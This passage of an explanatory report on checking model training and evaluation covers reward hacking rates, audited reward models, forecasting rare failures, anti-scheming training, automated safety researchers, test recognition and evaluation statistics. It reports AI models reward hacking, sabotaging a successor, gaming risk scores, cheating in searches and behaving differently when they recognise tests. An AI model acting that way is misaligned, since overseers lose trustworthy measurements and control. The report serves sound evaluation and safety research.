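BaitBench's overall reward hacking rate depends on a similar decision. One kind of task had random labels, so agents could learn nothing from the data. Agents often read the public test labels in these tasks, but the judges had instructions not to count this as reward hacking unless the final solution relied on it. The judges classified only 16.3% of runs on these tasks as reward hacking. Excluding these tasks raises the overall rate from 57.1% to 77.5%.

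Conditions that seem unrelated to honesty can also change the result. OpenAI's coding agent Codex stored test answers in 0.7% of runs on 145 contest problems with sound tests, but in 44.4% of runs on nine problems whose tests were faulty, for example because they rejected some valid answers. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but a benchmark with many faulty tests could make a model look much more dishonest than one with few. An agent that barely attempts a task also has little opportunity to cheat. The judges found reward hacking in 20.8% of all runs by the model Kimi K2.5, but in 46.8% of the runs in which it recorded at least one experiment.

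### When the independent scorer becomes part of training

When an independent scorer exposes a weakness in a model, training the model against that scorer can fix it, but the developer then needs a different scorer to check whether it did.

Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set while keeping the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The extra tests seem to help when an agent can combine the features but had no reason to try. They also make the visible set more like the hidden one, so the smaller gap on the database task is weaker evidence about kinds of use that neither set covers.

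Wang and colleagues tested the idea with reward models. During training they "audited" randomly chosen answers, replacing the ordinary reward with the gold reward, minus a penalty if the ordinary scorer had overrated the answer by too much. The gold models were no longer independent because they had helped train the model, so the researchers used two models from another family, Gemma, to compare the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

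Without audits, the trained model won 66.6% of comparisons under the Gemma judges, and 41% of its gain in ordinary reward did not show up in the gold models' scores. Auditing 2% of answers with a large fine cut that share to 20%, but the win rate was almost unchanged at 67.2%. A developer who had kept the gold models as the final test would have reported a major improvement that barely appeared in the unused judges' results.

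Auditing 20% of answers, with a fine one tenth as large, raised the win rate to 71.4%. So the gold reward could improve the model when used in training this way. But adding scorers does not always help. When Wang and colleagues trained against the lower of two ordinary reward models' scores, the win rate was 61.4%, lower than with no audits.

They also tried auditing only the answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which may mean the model had begun to learn where the audits started. The effect was small, and its difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

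Gehrmann recommends that people who build training scorers and people who build evaluation measures share their methods but not use each other's scorers in place of their own. A developer needs at least two scorers that are not used in training, one to find faults during development and another reserved for testing the final claim. For example, if LinkedIn picked the best of its five training methods by the Llama judge's scores, it would need a different judge for the final figure.

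## How can safety training be checked beyond the measure it optimised?

Safety training is meant to make bad behaviour rare, so the evidence that it worked is that testers stop seeing that behaviour. If a model lied in 10% of test conversations before training and in none afterwards, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to lie in ways the scorer misses or to behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test. Users of a coding model soon find out if its high score was misleading, because the programs fail. But a safety failure may come up only once in millions of requests, and users are unlikely to notice bad behaviour that a model hides.

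### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Suppose a chat model complies with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test on a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion prompts from real users would include about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies how to estimate the worst of these failures from a small sample.

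They used a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. It needs a risk score that shows how close the model came to failing on each prompt, even if it didn't fail. If p is the probability of a forbidden reply, the score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. The analyst scores a sample of M prompts, called the fit set, and ranks them. The i-th highest score is treated as one that a share i/(M + 1) of all prompts would reach. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises, so the analyst fits a line to the top ten and extends it to rarer prompts.

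Here is an invented example with a fit set of 999 prompts, whose top scores lie exactly on a line.

| Share of prompts scoring this high | Risk score | Probability of a forbidden reply | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 0.000000002 | Tenth-highest in the sample |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.0006 | Highest in the sample |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 0.07 | Extended line |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 | Extended line |

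No prompt in the sample was likely to cause a failure, but the line predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will get a forbidden reply at least 37% of the time.

The forecast fails if the true scores curve away from the line, or if real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the sample missed. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, basing the risk score on the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

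#### Training the model to suit the forecast

Part of the forecast error is sampling noise, which no training can remove. The rest depends on the pattern of the model's own risk scores, so Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model and left the forecasting method alone. At each step, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small fit set and a large set that stood in for deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set and computed

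loss = Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where the sum runs over deployment scores too rare for the fit set to reach. The weights wⱼ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance.

A model could lower this loss by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its common scores until the line reaches the rare high ones. To prevent this, the training used a mask that let it lower a prompt's score but not raise it. It also used a KL penalty to discourage other changes in behaviour.

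Their main test was a password game. The model's instructions contain a secret password and forbid revealing it, and every user prompt is an attempt to extract it. The risk score uses the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 33 passwords and held out seven. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so about 87% of the 44-prompt fit sets contained none of them.

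On the held-out passwords, the forecasts' average squared error in log10 probability fell from 3.08 to 0.070. Roughly, the forecasts went from being off by a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8. Schwarzer and Niekum report an improvement of about 60-fold, which is the average of the ratios from ten runs; dividing one average error by the other gives 44-fold. Recalibrating the forecasts, or training the model directly to lower its risk scores, reduced the error by less than 6-fold.

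The extra accuracy has little practical value in this experiment. Both kinds of training cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving it so small that it doesn't matter whether the estimate is off by a factor of two or fifty. A gentler version of the training is a more useful test of the idea because it left more of the original risk in place. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts.

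### Checks with measurements that training never used

The improvement carries over to new passwords, but testing on these still used the forecasting method and risk score from training. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed each in turn.

They gave the model stricter instructions for the harder version of the game and wrote new prompts to get around them. The squared error fell 171-fold when measured with the method used in training, and 153- to 267-fold with five methods not used in training. Some of these fitted the line to a different number of scores, and another fitted a different curve. The model had therefore not just learned the quirks of one method, although all six methods extrapolate from the same risk score.

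The 171-fold figure also depends on a poor starting point, because the fitted line was off by several orders of magnitude for the untrained model. That model almost always leaked the password on its worst prompt, so always forecasting that a leak was certain would have given a squared error of only 0.017.

The risk score covers only the first token, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in its reply. An audit checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a model with 4 billion weights. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies (4.8%), and 170 of those leaks came after the first token, so the audit could detect delayed leaks. It found no leaks at any position in the trained versions, including the one trained directly to lower its risk scores.

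If the 8,064 replies were independent, finding no leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.04%. The replies came from only 21 combinations of password and training run, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The researchers searched for the password itself, so they would probably have missed a reply that only hinted at it.

#### Better forecasts from worse models

The forecast error can't serve as a safety score because a model can become easier to predict while becoming more likely to leak. In five runs without the mask, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability on held-out passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the mask and otherwise the same early recipe, the model became much safer, but the forecast error rose to 6.36. Only a later recipe, which drew a new random split at every step and made two other changes, improved both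 the forecast and safety.

A different problem appeared in the first training runs on toxic prompts, where the models collapsed while their scores improved. The forecast error fell in all 12 runs, and five unused forecasting methods showed an improvement in all 60 comparisons. But on 256 ordinary prompts, every trained model's most likely first token was a pair of asterisks. The models' risk scores were excellent because a reply that begins with asterisks doesn't begin with an offensive word. When Schwarzer and Niekum gave 16 ordinary prompts to three of the models, they got no usable reply, and most replies consisted of asterisks.

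The KL penalty failed to prevent the collapse because it compared the models at the first token of the default output, which opens a section of written reasoning, while the risk score was computed at the first token of a reply without such reasoning. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. After they moved the penalty and switched to the gentler training, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

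Sixty comparisons with held-out forecasting methods did not reveal a fault that a few ordinary questions exposed. All 60 used the same risk score, which did not measure whether the replies made sense.

Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge several limits to their tests. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, their main tasks were artificial, and their natural prompts came from a single collection. The new prompts they tested were all of kinds used in training. In one experiment, the fit and deployment sets contained different kinds of prompt, but training had used the same split, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles an unforeseen change in prompts.

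### Anti-scheming training on unlike scenarios

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. A scheming model would try to hide its aims, so training that removes the visible signs may have either removed the scheming or taught the model to conceal it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an attempt to tell these outcomes apart. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, worked with OpenAI on the study.

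Researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions. The training situations all tempted the models to break rules secretly. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that tempted the models to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage, reward hacking and deliberately doing badly on a test. The settings ranged from software engineering to game theory.

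| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Reasoning that mentions a test, before | Reasoning that mentions a test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Memorised responses to the training situations are very unlikely to explain such a large drop across such different tasks. But after training, both models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested makes covert actions less likely. Apollo Research therefore warns that some of the improvement may come from the models recognising the tests.

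A rough calculation suggests that the models' stated awareness of being tested could explain at most part of the fall in covert actions. If every o3 run that mentioned a test after training would otherwise have included a covert action, the rate would have been 4.9%, still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini it would have been 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before. The calculation doesn't cover runs in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

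The researchers also trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then tested whether anti-scheming training would remove this goal. The training largely suppressed it, but further probing found cases where the model still acted on it. The researchers did not teach the model to resist the anti-scheming training, as a real schemer might. Later training on other skills, such as coding, raised the rate of o4-mini's covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes that the method is not sufficient for future models.

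### Evaluations withheld from automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do the safety training. They asked the agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and sharing their results.

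The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's skill score was the share of the possible improvement over the untrained model that it achieved. The combined score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark got zero overall.

| Evaluation | Role in the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | Agents saw the names and scores, but no test questions | Scores rose for all ten faults |
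| One further benchmark per fault | Hidden from the agents; later used to choose among the leading methods | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten |
| Petri, an automated audit | None | The chosen method did better on almost every fault and conversation length |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | None | The gains on the hidden benchmark persisted |

Petri uses one language model to invent scenarios and talk to the model under test, and a judge to score the worst behaviour in each conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri's results to make any choices in this experiment, so they treat Petri as the final test and the hidden benchmark as a validation set for the chosen methods.

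Some hidden benchmarks differed more than others from the training benchmarks. The one for following instructions planted in a document tested agents using tools, rather than plain text. The one for power-seeking used new games from a collection that already supplied two of the three training scores. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise.

The training scores overstate the gains. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the agents' figure is the best of many attempts, around 150 for a typical fault, while the humans could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance.

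The check for lost ability was weak because it rejected a method only if the drop was statistically significant, which for instruction-following meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but it is very unlikely that all ten scores would have fallen if the training had no effect on this ability.

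In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri as the score to improve. The corrected model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. The 65% is a training score because Petri was part of the search.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these checks are reliable only if a model behaves in a test as it does in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations but recognises half of all tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate will be 5%. If training raises recognition to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. New scenarios won't reveal the problem if they also look like tests, and neither will a second scorer, because the behaviour it scores is good.

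Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a collection of 746 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models are catching up, after showing almost no recognition of tests a few months earlier.

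Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can recognise when prompted, but it may not consider the question otherwise. This method also relies on honest answers. Li and colleagues found that the ranking could change depending on which models had produced the real records. Examining a model's internal activity avoids the need to ask. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

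#### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when the models say they are being tested, but a newer model may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

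A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study that OpenAI researchers published in November. The researchers tested whether six models, working as coding agents, respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test.

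The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a developer can't correct for a model recognizing a test by assuming that tests always make models look safer.

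Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with users. Outside evaluators usually lack such access. One declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

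Tests before release are still a poor substitute for observing a model in real use. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets, but says that the most worrying behaviours are still difficult to find before release.

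## Which checks does each kind of claim need?

Most claims about a model don't need every possible check. The training log is enough to show that the loss fell, but a claim that the model will serve users better next year needs new tasks, a different scorer and time to see the results. The table lists the minimum evidence for five common claims.

| Claim | Tasks | Scorer | Simple baseline | What doesn't follow |
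|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Training worked" | Training tasks, with nothing held out | The training scorer | The same model before training | It will do better on any other task |
| "It does better on new tasks of this kind" | Unused tasks from the same source, with related tasks kept on one side of the split | The training scorer is enough | The earlier model on the same tasks, and a cheap rule such as climatology | Users will find its work better |
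| "It does better on different tasks" | Several whole families of task kept out of training | A scorer that someone has checked on those families | The earlier model on the same families | It does better on families nobody tested |
| "Its work is better by the user's standard" | Unused tasks sampled from users' real requests | Real outcomes, or users or experts who don't know which model did the work | The earlier model's work and, if possible, a person's, under the same scorer | Other users would agree |
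| "It will do better next year" | Tasks that arise after the developer freezes the model | The user's standard, applied once the results are in | The best free alternative, and the earlier model after recalibration | Its lead will outlast the period tested |

A developer who credits a new training method with a better training score also needs to compare that score with the same model's score after an equal amount of training with the old method.

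A claim about next year's performance is the hardest to support, because even a full year of live results may not be enough. Evaluations of learned weather models have covered a few years at most, and Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) urge caution in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* because the atmosphere also changes over longer periods. For example, results from a year without El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a year with one.

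### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose model A solves 230 of 400 tasks and model B solves 250, a difference of 5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for judging such a result. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks,

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With accuracy near 60%, this is about 2.4 points for each model. The standard error of the difference is

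√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, task by task. If the models sat separate tests, r is 0 and the standard error is about 3.5 points. The difference is then 1.4 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. If they sat the same tasks and r is 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The same difference is now 2.3 standard errors, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time.

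Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. With a correlation of 0.6, both models solve about 201 of the tasks and both fail about 121, and these tasks don't help tell the models apart. On the remaining 78, B alone succeeds 49 times and A alone 29 times, a split that would be rare if the models were equally good.

Two complications weaken the result further. First, suppose the tasks come from 40 software projects, ten from each, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.1 within a project. The variance of the average difference then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Second, suppose retraining either model with a new random seed would change its true pass rate by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation). This adds uncertainty if the claim is about the training method, not just these two trained models.

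| What the calculation includes | Standard error of the difference, in points | Size of a 5-point difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| The same tasks | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| The same tasks, in related groups | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| The same, with one training run per method | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The correction for related tasks can be much larger than this. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, but raised it by 10% on another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software gives standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 2.2 points would then be between 3.7 and 5.5 points when corrected.

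Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, reports that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question therefore greatly reduces the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

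A model's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain, and averaging answers doesn't remove that luck. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. One model can clearly outscore another on the benchmark without there being enough evidence to tell which would do better on other similar questions.

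#### How many tasks are enough?

An evaluator can estimate the necessary number of tasks in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

tasks, where v is the variance of the difference between the models on one task. In the example v is 0.192, so detecting 5 points takes about 600 independent tasks, or 1,150 with the grouping by project. With 400 independent tasks, the chance is only 63%. Miller works through a case with different assumptions, in which detecting 3 points takes about 1,000 questions.

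Claims that nothing changed need an equivalence test, because a change that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If a model's score on general knowledge falls by 1 point after safety training, with a standard error of 2.2, the drop isn't significant, but the data can't rule out a true loss of 4.6 points. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large a change they would treat as negligible, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument* pairs the equivalence test with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference the method reports is a false alarm.

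### From the claim to the published result

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for such evaluations as "only beginning to emerge." Weather forecasting offers two detailed examples. In October 2026, Aitken and colleagues published proposed criteria for forecasts that governments and charities send to farmers in poorer countries, though no organisation certifies forecasts against them yet. The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which the World Meteorological Organization supports, is already collecting forecasts from physics-based models, learned models and hybrids of the two. By July 2026, 11 forecasting institutions had contributed 42 sets of forecasts, according to McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*.

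#### Fix the claim and the scores

Aitken and colleagues imagine an agriculture minister who wants to help farmers choose dry days for harvesting. The minister checks that a global weather model has a low error for rainfall and distributes its forecasts. The model often predicts light rain on days that stay dry, a known fault of several leading learned models. These mistakes hardly affect its squared error, but they make it predict more than twice as many wet days as occur, so farmers see few chances to harvest. To test whether the forecasts could help farmers choose dry days, the minister would have needed to compare the number of dry days predicted with the number that occurred.

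The evaluator should also score what the user receives. If farmers get a yes-or-no warning, that warning is the forecast to test, even if it is based on a detailed set of probabilities.

Pre-registration means publicly recording the target and the scoring method before the results exist. Without it, a forecaster can try several definitions of a "dry spell" and keep the one that makes the model look best. Aitken and colleagues allow later changes if the forecaster explains them and reports results under both definitions. They also want small changes in a threshold to have little effect on the results. If the limit for a dry spell is 5 mm of rain and 5.1 mm falls, a model that predicted no dry spell may score well without helping anyone.

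For a language model, the record should cover the tasks, the scorer, the number of answers per task and the smallest difference that would matter. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, acknowledges that evaluators sometimes need to revise prompts or marking instructions after seeing early answers. It recommends documenting each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Making these revisions on a separate set of tasks prevents them from being tuned to the final test.

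#### Lock the final test

WP-MIP uses 122 ten-day forecasts that start three days apart throughout 2024. The organisers chose that year because many learned models train on data up to 2022, with some later fine-tuning. Institutions can add new forecasts but can't modify those already in the archive.

An institution could still have chosen among versions of its model based on their results for 2024. Only forecasts registered in advance would prevent that.

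A lock also depends on people knowing what happened during development. If AI agents build a forecasting model, they might use the test data without the researchers knowing. Aitken and colleagues therefore require that humans be able to certify that the developers followed the rules, but they don't specify how.

#### Choose a baseline that someone would really use

Under the farmers' criteria, a company selling a private model has to show that the model beats the leading open models at the specific task. Ideally, the evaluator first corrects the open models for bias and recalibrates them for that task, since any competent user could do the same.

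Simple baselines can be surprisingly strong. Eric Floehr, whose company ForecastWatch compares commercial forecasts, reports in Meteorological Technology International that persistence (predicting that current conditions will continue) beats some providers' real forecasts, especially for wind. Floehr was promoting his company's new accuracy awards, but this finding is unflattering to the providers who might win them.

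WP-MIP also separates a model's quality from the quality of its starting data by letting institutions run their models from both their own analysis of the atmosphere and ECMWF's. The Canadian and US learned models had smaller errors three to seven days ahead when they started from ECMWF's analysis. That analysis may be better starting data, or the models may perform better with data that resemble their training set, which included ECMWF analyses. A German model trained on other data should help distinguish these explanations once its runs from ECMWF's analysis are available.

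#### Compare the training score with an independent one

An independent scorer is often too expensive to use on every answer, but using it on a sample can show whether the cheaper scorer is still reliable. The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Jarmak (2026) shows in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that small samples can make detection rates unreliable. If 2% of outputs are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defective outputs, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the evaluator reviews 40 defective outputs instead, one miss changes the rate by 2.5 points, but the results then have to be weighted by how common each kind of output is in real use.

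During training, the developer should repeat the comparison at regular intervals. Here is an invented example.

| Training stage | Training score | Independent score | Independent gain per point of training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 46 | 39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 52 | 42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 57 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | −0.67 |

All the improvement in the independent score came before stage 3, even though the two scores have a correlation of 0.79 over the whole run. The developer should therefore look at the most recent gains. A single drop of 2 points could be noise, and averaging neighbouring stages makes the trend clearer. In one of Wang's examples, averaging over five successive versions of each model raised the difference between two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Even a steady trend can depend on the particular questions, because the model answers the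 same ones at each stage. If the developer uses these results to decide when to stop training, the final claim needs another scorer and fresh tasks.

WP-MIP's early results show why a second score matters. Beyond seven days, the China Meteorological Administration's learned model had the lowest squared error for temperature, but its ten-day wind forecasts had too little energy, even in patterns about 8,000 km across. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think this was probably because the developers had fine-tuned the model to reduce squared error on forecasts up to ten days long. The German model, trained only on three-hour steps, kept more realistic energy, but its errors grew faster. The project next plans to have working meteorologists judge rainfall forecasts without knowing which model made them.

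#### Report every result, then refresh the test

An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. Aitken and colleagues therefore warn against basing a headline on the region or threshold where a model happened to do best, and ask forecasters to report the standard scores alongside any others they prefer.

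How a report combines scores can also change the winner. ForecastWatch once averaged each provider's rank across several measures. Floehr says in about 44% of these combined categories, the winner had a lower accuracy score than a provider it beat. The company now averages the accuracy scores instead and publishes the full ranking.

The test eventually needs replacing. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect new models to train on data from 2024, which would end its use as a held-out year. A new test may be easier or harder, so the evaluator should run some models on both. Changing the scoring scale also makes scores hard to compare. ForecastWatch set its scale using forecast errors from 2021 to 2024 and applies it unchanged each year. If it recalculated the scale annually, a provider could improve and still see its score fall because its competitors had improved faster.

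### Spending a limited budget

Evaluators can spend money on more questions, more answers per question or better scoring. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Collecting the same 1,980 answers from 1,980 different questions would lower this to about 4.2 points. New questions are therefore better value if they are cheap to obtain, but repeated answers may be better value if an expert needs a day to write each question.

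Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of expert reviews by combining them with automatic scoring. Suppose a test suite passes 60% of 2,000 programs, and experts review a random 200. In that sample, the tests pass 61% and the experts accept 45%, all of which also passed the tests. The tests overstate quality by 16 points in the sample, and subtracting that from 60% gives an estimate of 44% for the full set. Its standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the expert sample alone. Matching that precision with expert reviews alone would take about 340 of them.

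Cheap automated scoring can also narrow what people choose to measure. The International Network warns that automating tests favours abilities that a machine can easily score, and suggests using automated tests for screening alongside periodic human review. A developer comparing 50 versions during the week might use only automated tests, then pay experts to review a version when it is ready for release. The expert review is unnecessary only if users don't need the model to meet the experts' standard.

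### Secrecy and reproducibility

Keeping test questions private protects them from contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. Researchers can contribute data and tasks, and NIST reports how leading models perform on them.

But outsiders can't find faulty questions they can't see. Reviewers who audited SWE-bench found many broken tests because they could read both the tasks and the test code. Aitken and colleagues prefer evaluators to make data and code public, or at least available on request, because code can contain mistakes that don't show in a written description. WP-MIP likewise publishes its forecasts and archive software.

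An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing sample tasks, the scoring code and a hash of the questions, letting an outside auditor inspect the full test, and releasing everything once the test is no longer used. But when a commercial model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every question, so the evaluator must either rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or use each one only once.

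### When the independent score has a different aim

A developer could object that independent scoring tests a model on something it was never meant to do. Bröcker and colleagues leave this question open. They suggest that training and testing with the same score may be circular, but that using different scores might put a model at an unfair disadvantage.

Whether the objection holds depends on the claim. A developer who says only that a weather model has a low squared error can be right even if the model predicts storms that are too weak. But if the developer offers the model for storm warnings, the training objective doesn't excuse this flaw, because the people receiving the warnings need to know how strong the wind will be.

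The objection is more persuasive when the model could have met the standard but nobody told it the standard. A coding agent may break a project's conventions because its instructions left them out. Testing it with and without those conventions in its instructions would show how much of the problem comes from missing information. For a forecasting model, the equivalent is to score both the raw and the recalibrated output.

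Bröcker and colleagues also think evaluators should include criteria on which learned models do badly, because anyone selling forecasts has a reason to choose criteria that favour their own model. This is a sensible defence against selective reporting, but picking a criterion because a model fails it is also selective. A fairer method is to choose criteria based on the decisions users make, before seeing any scores, and apply them to every kind of model. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues point out that meteorologists often assume, perhaps without justification, that conventional models are physically realistic. WP-MIP could check whether a forecast's energy gains and losses balance, which is difficult to achieve even with established physics-based models.
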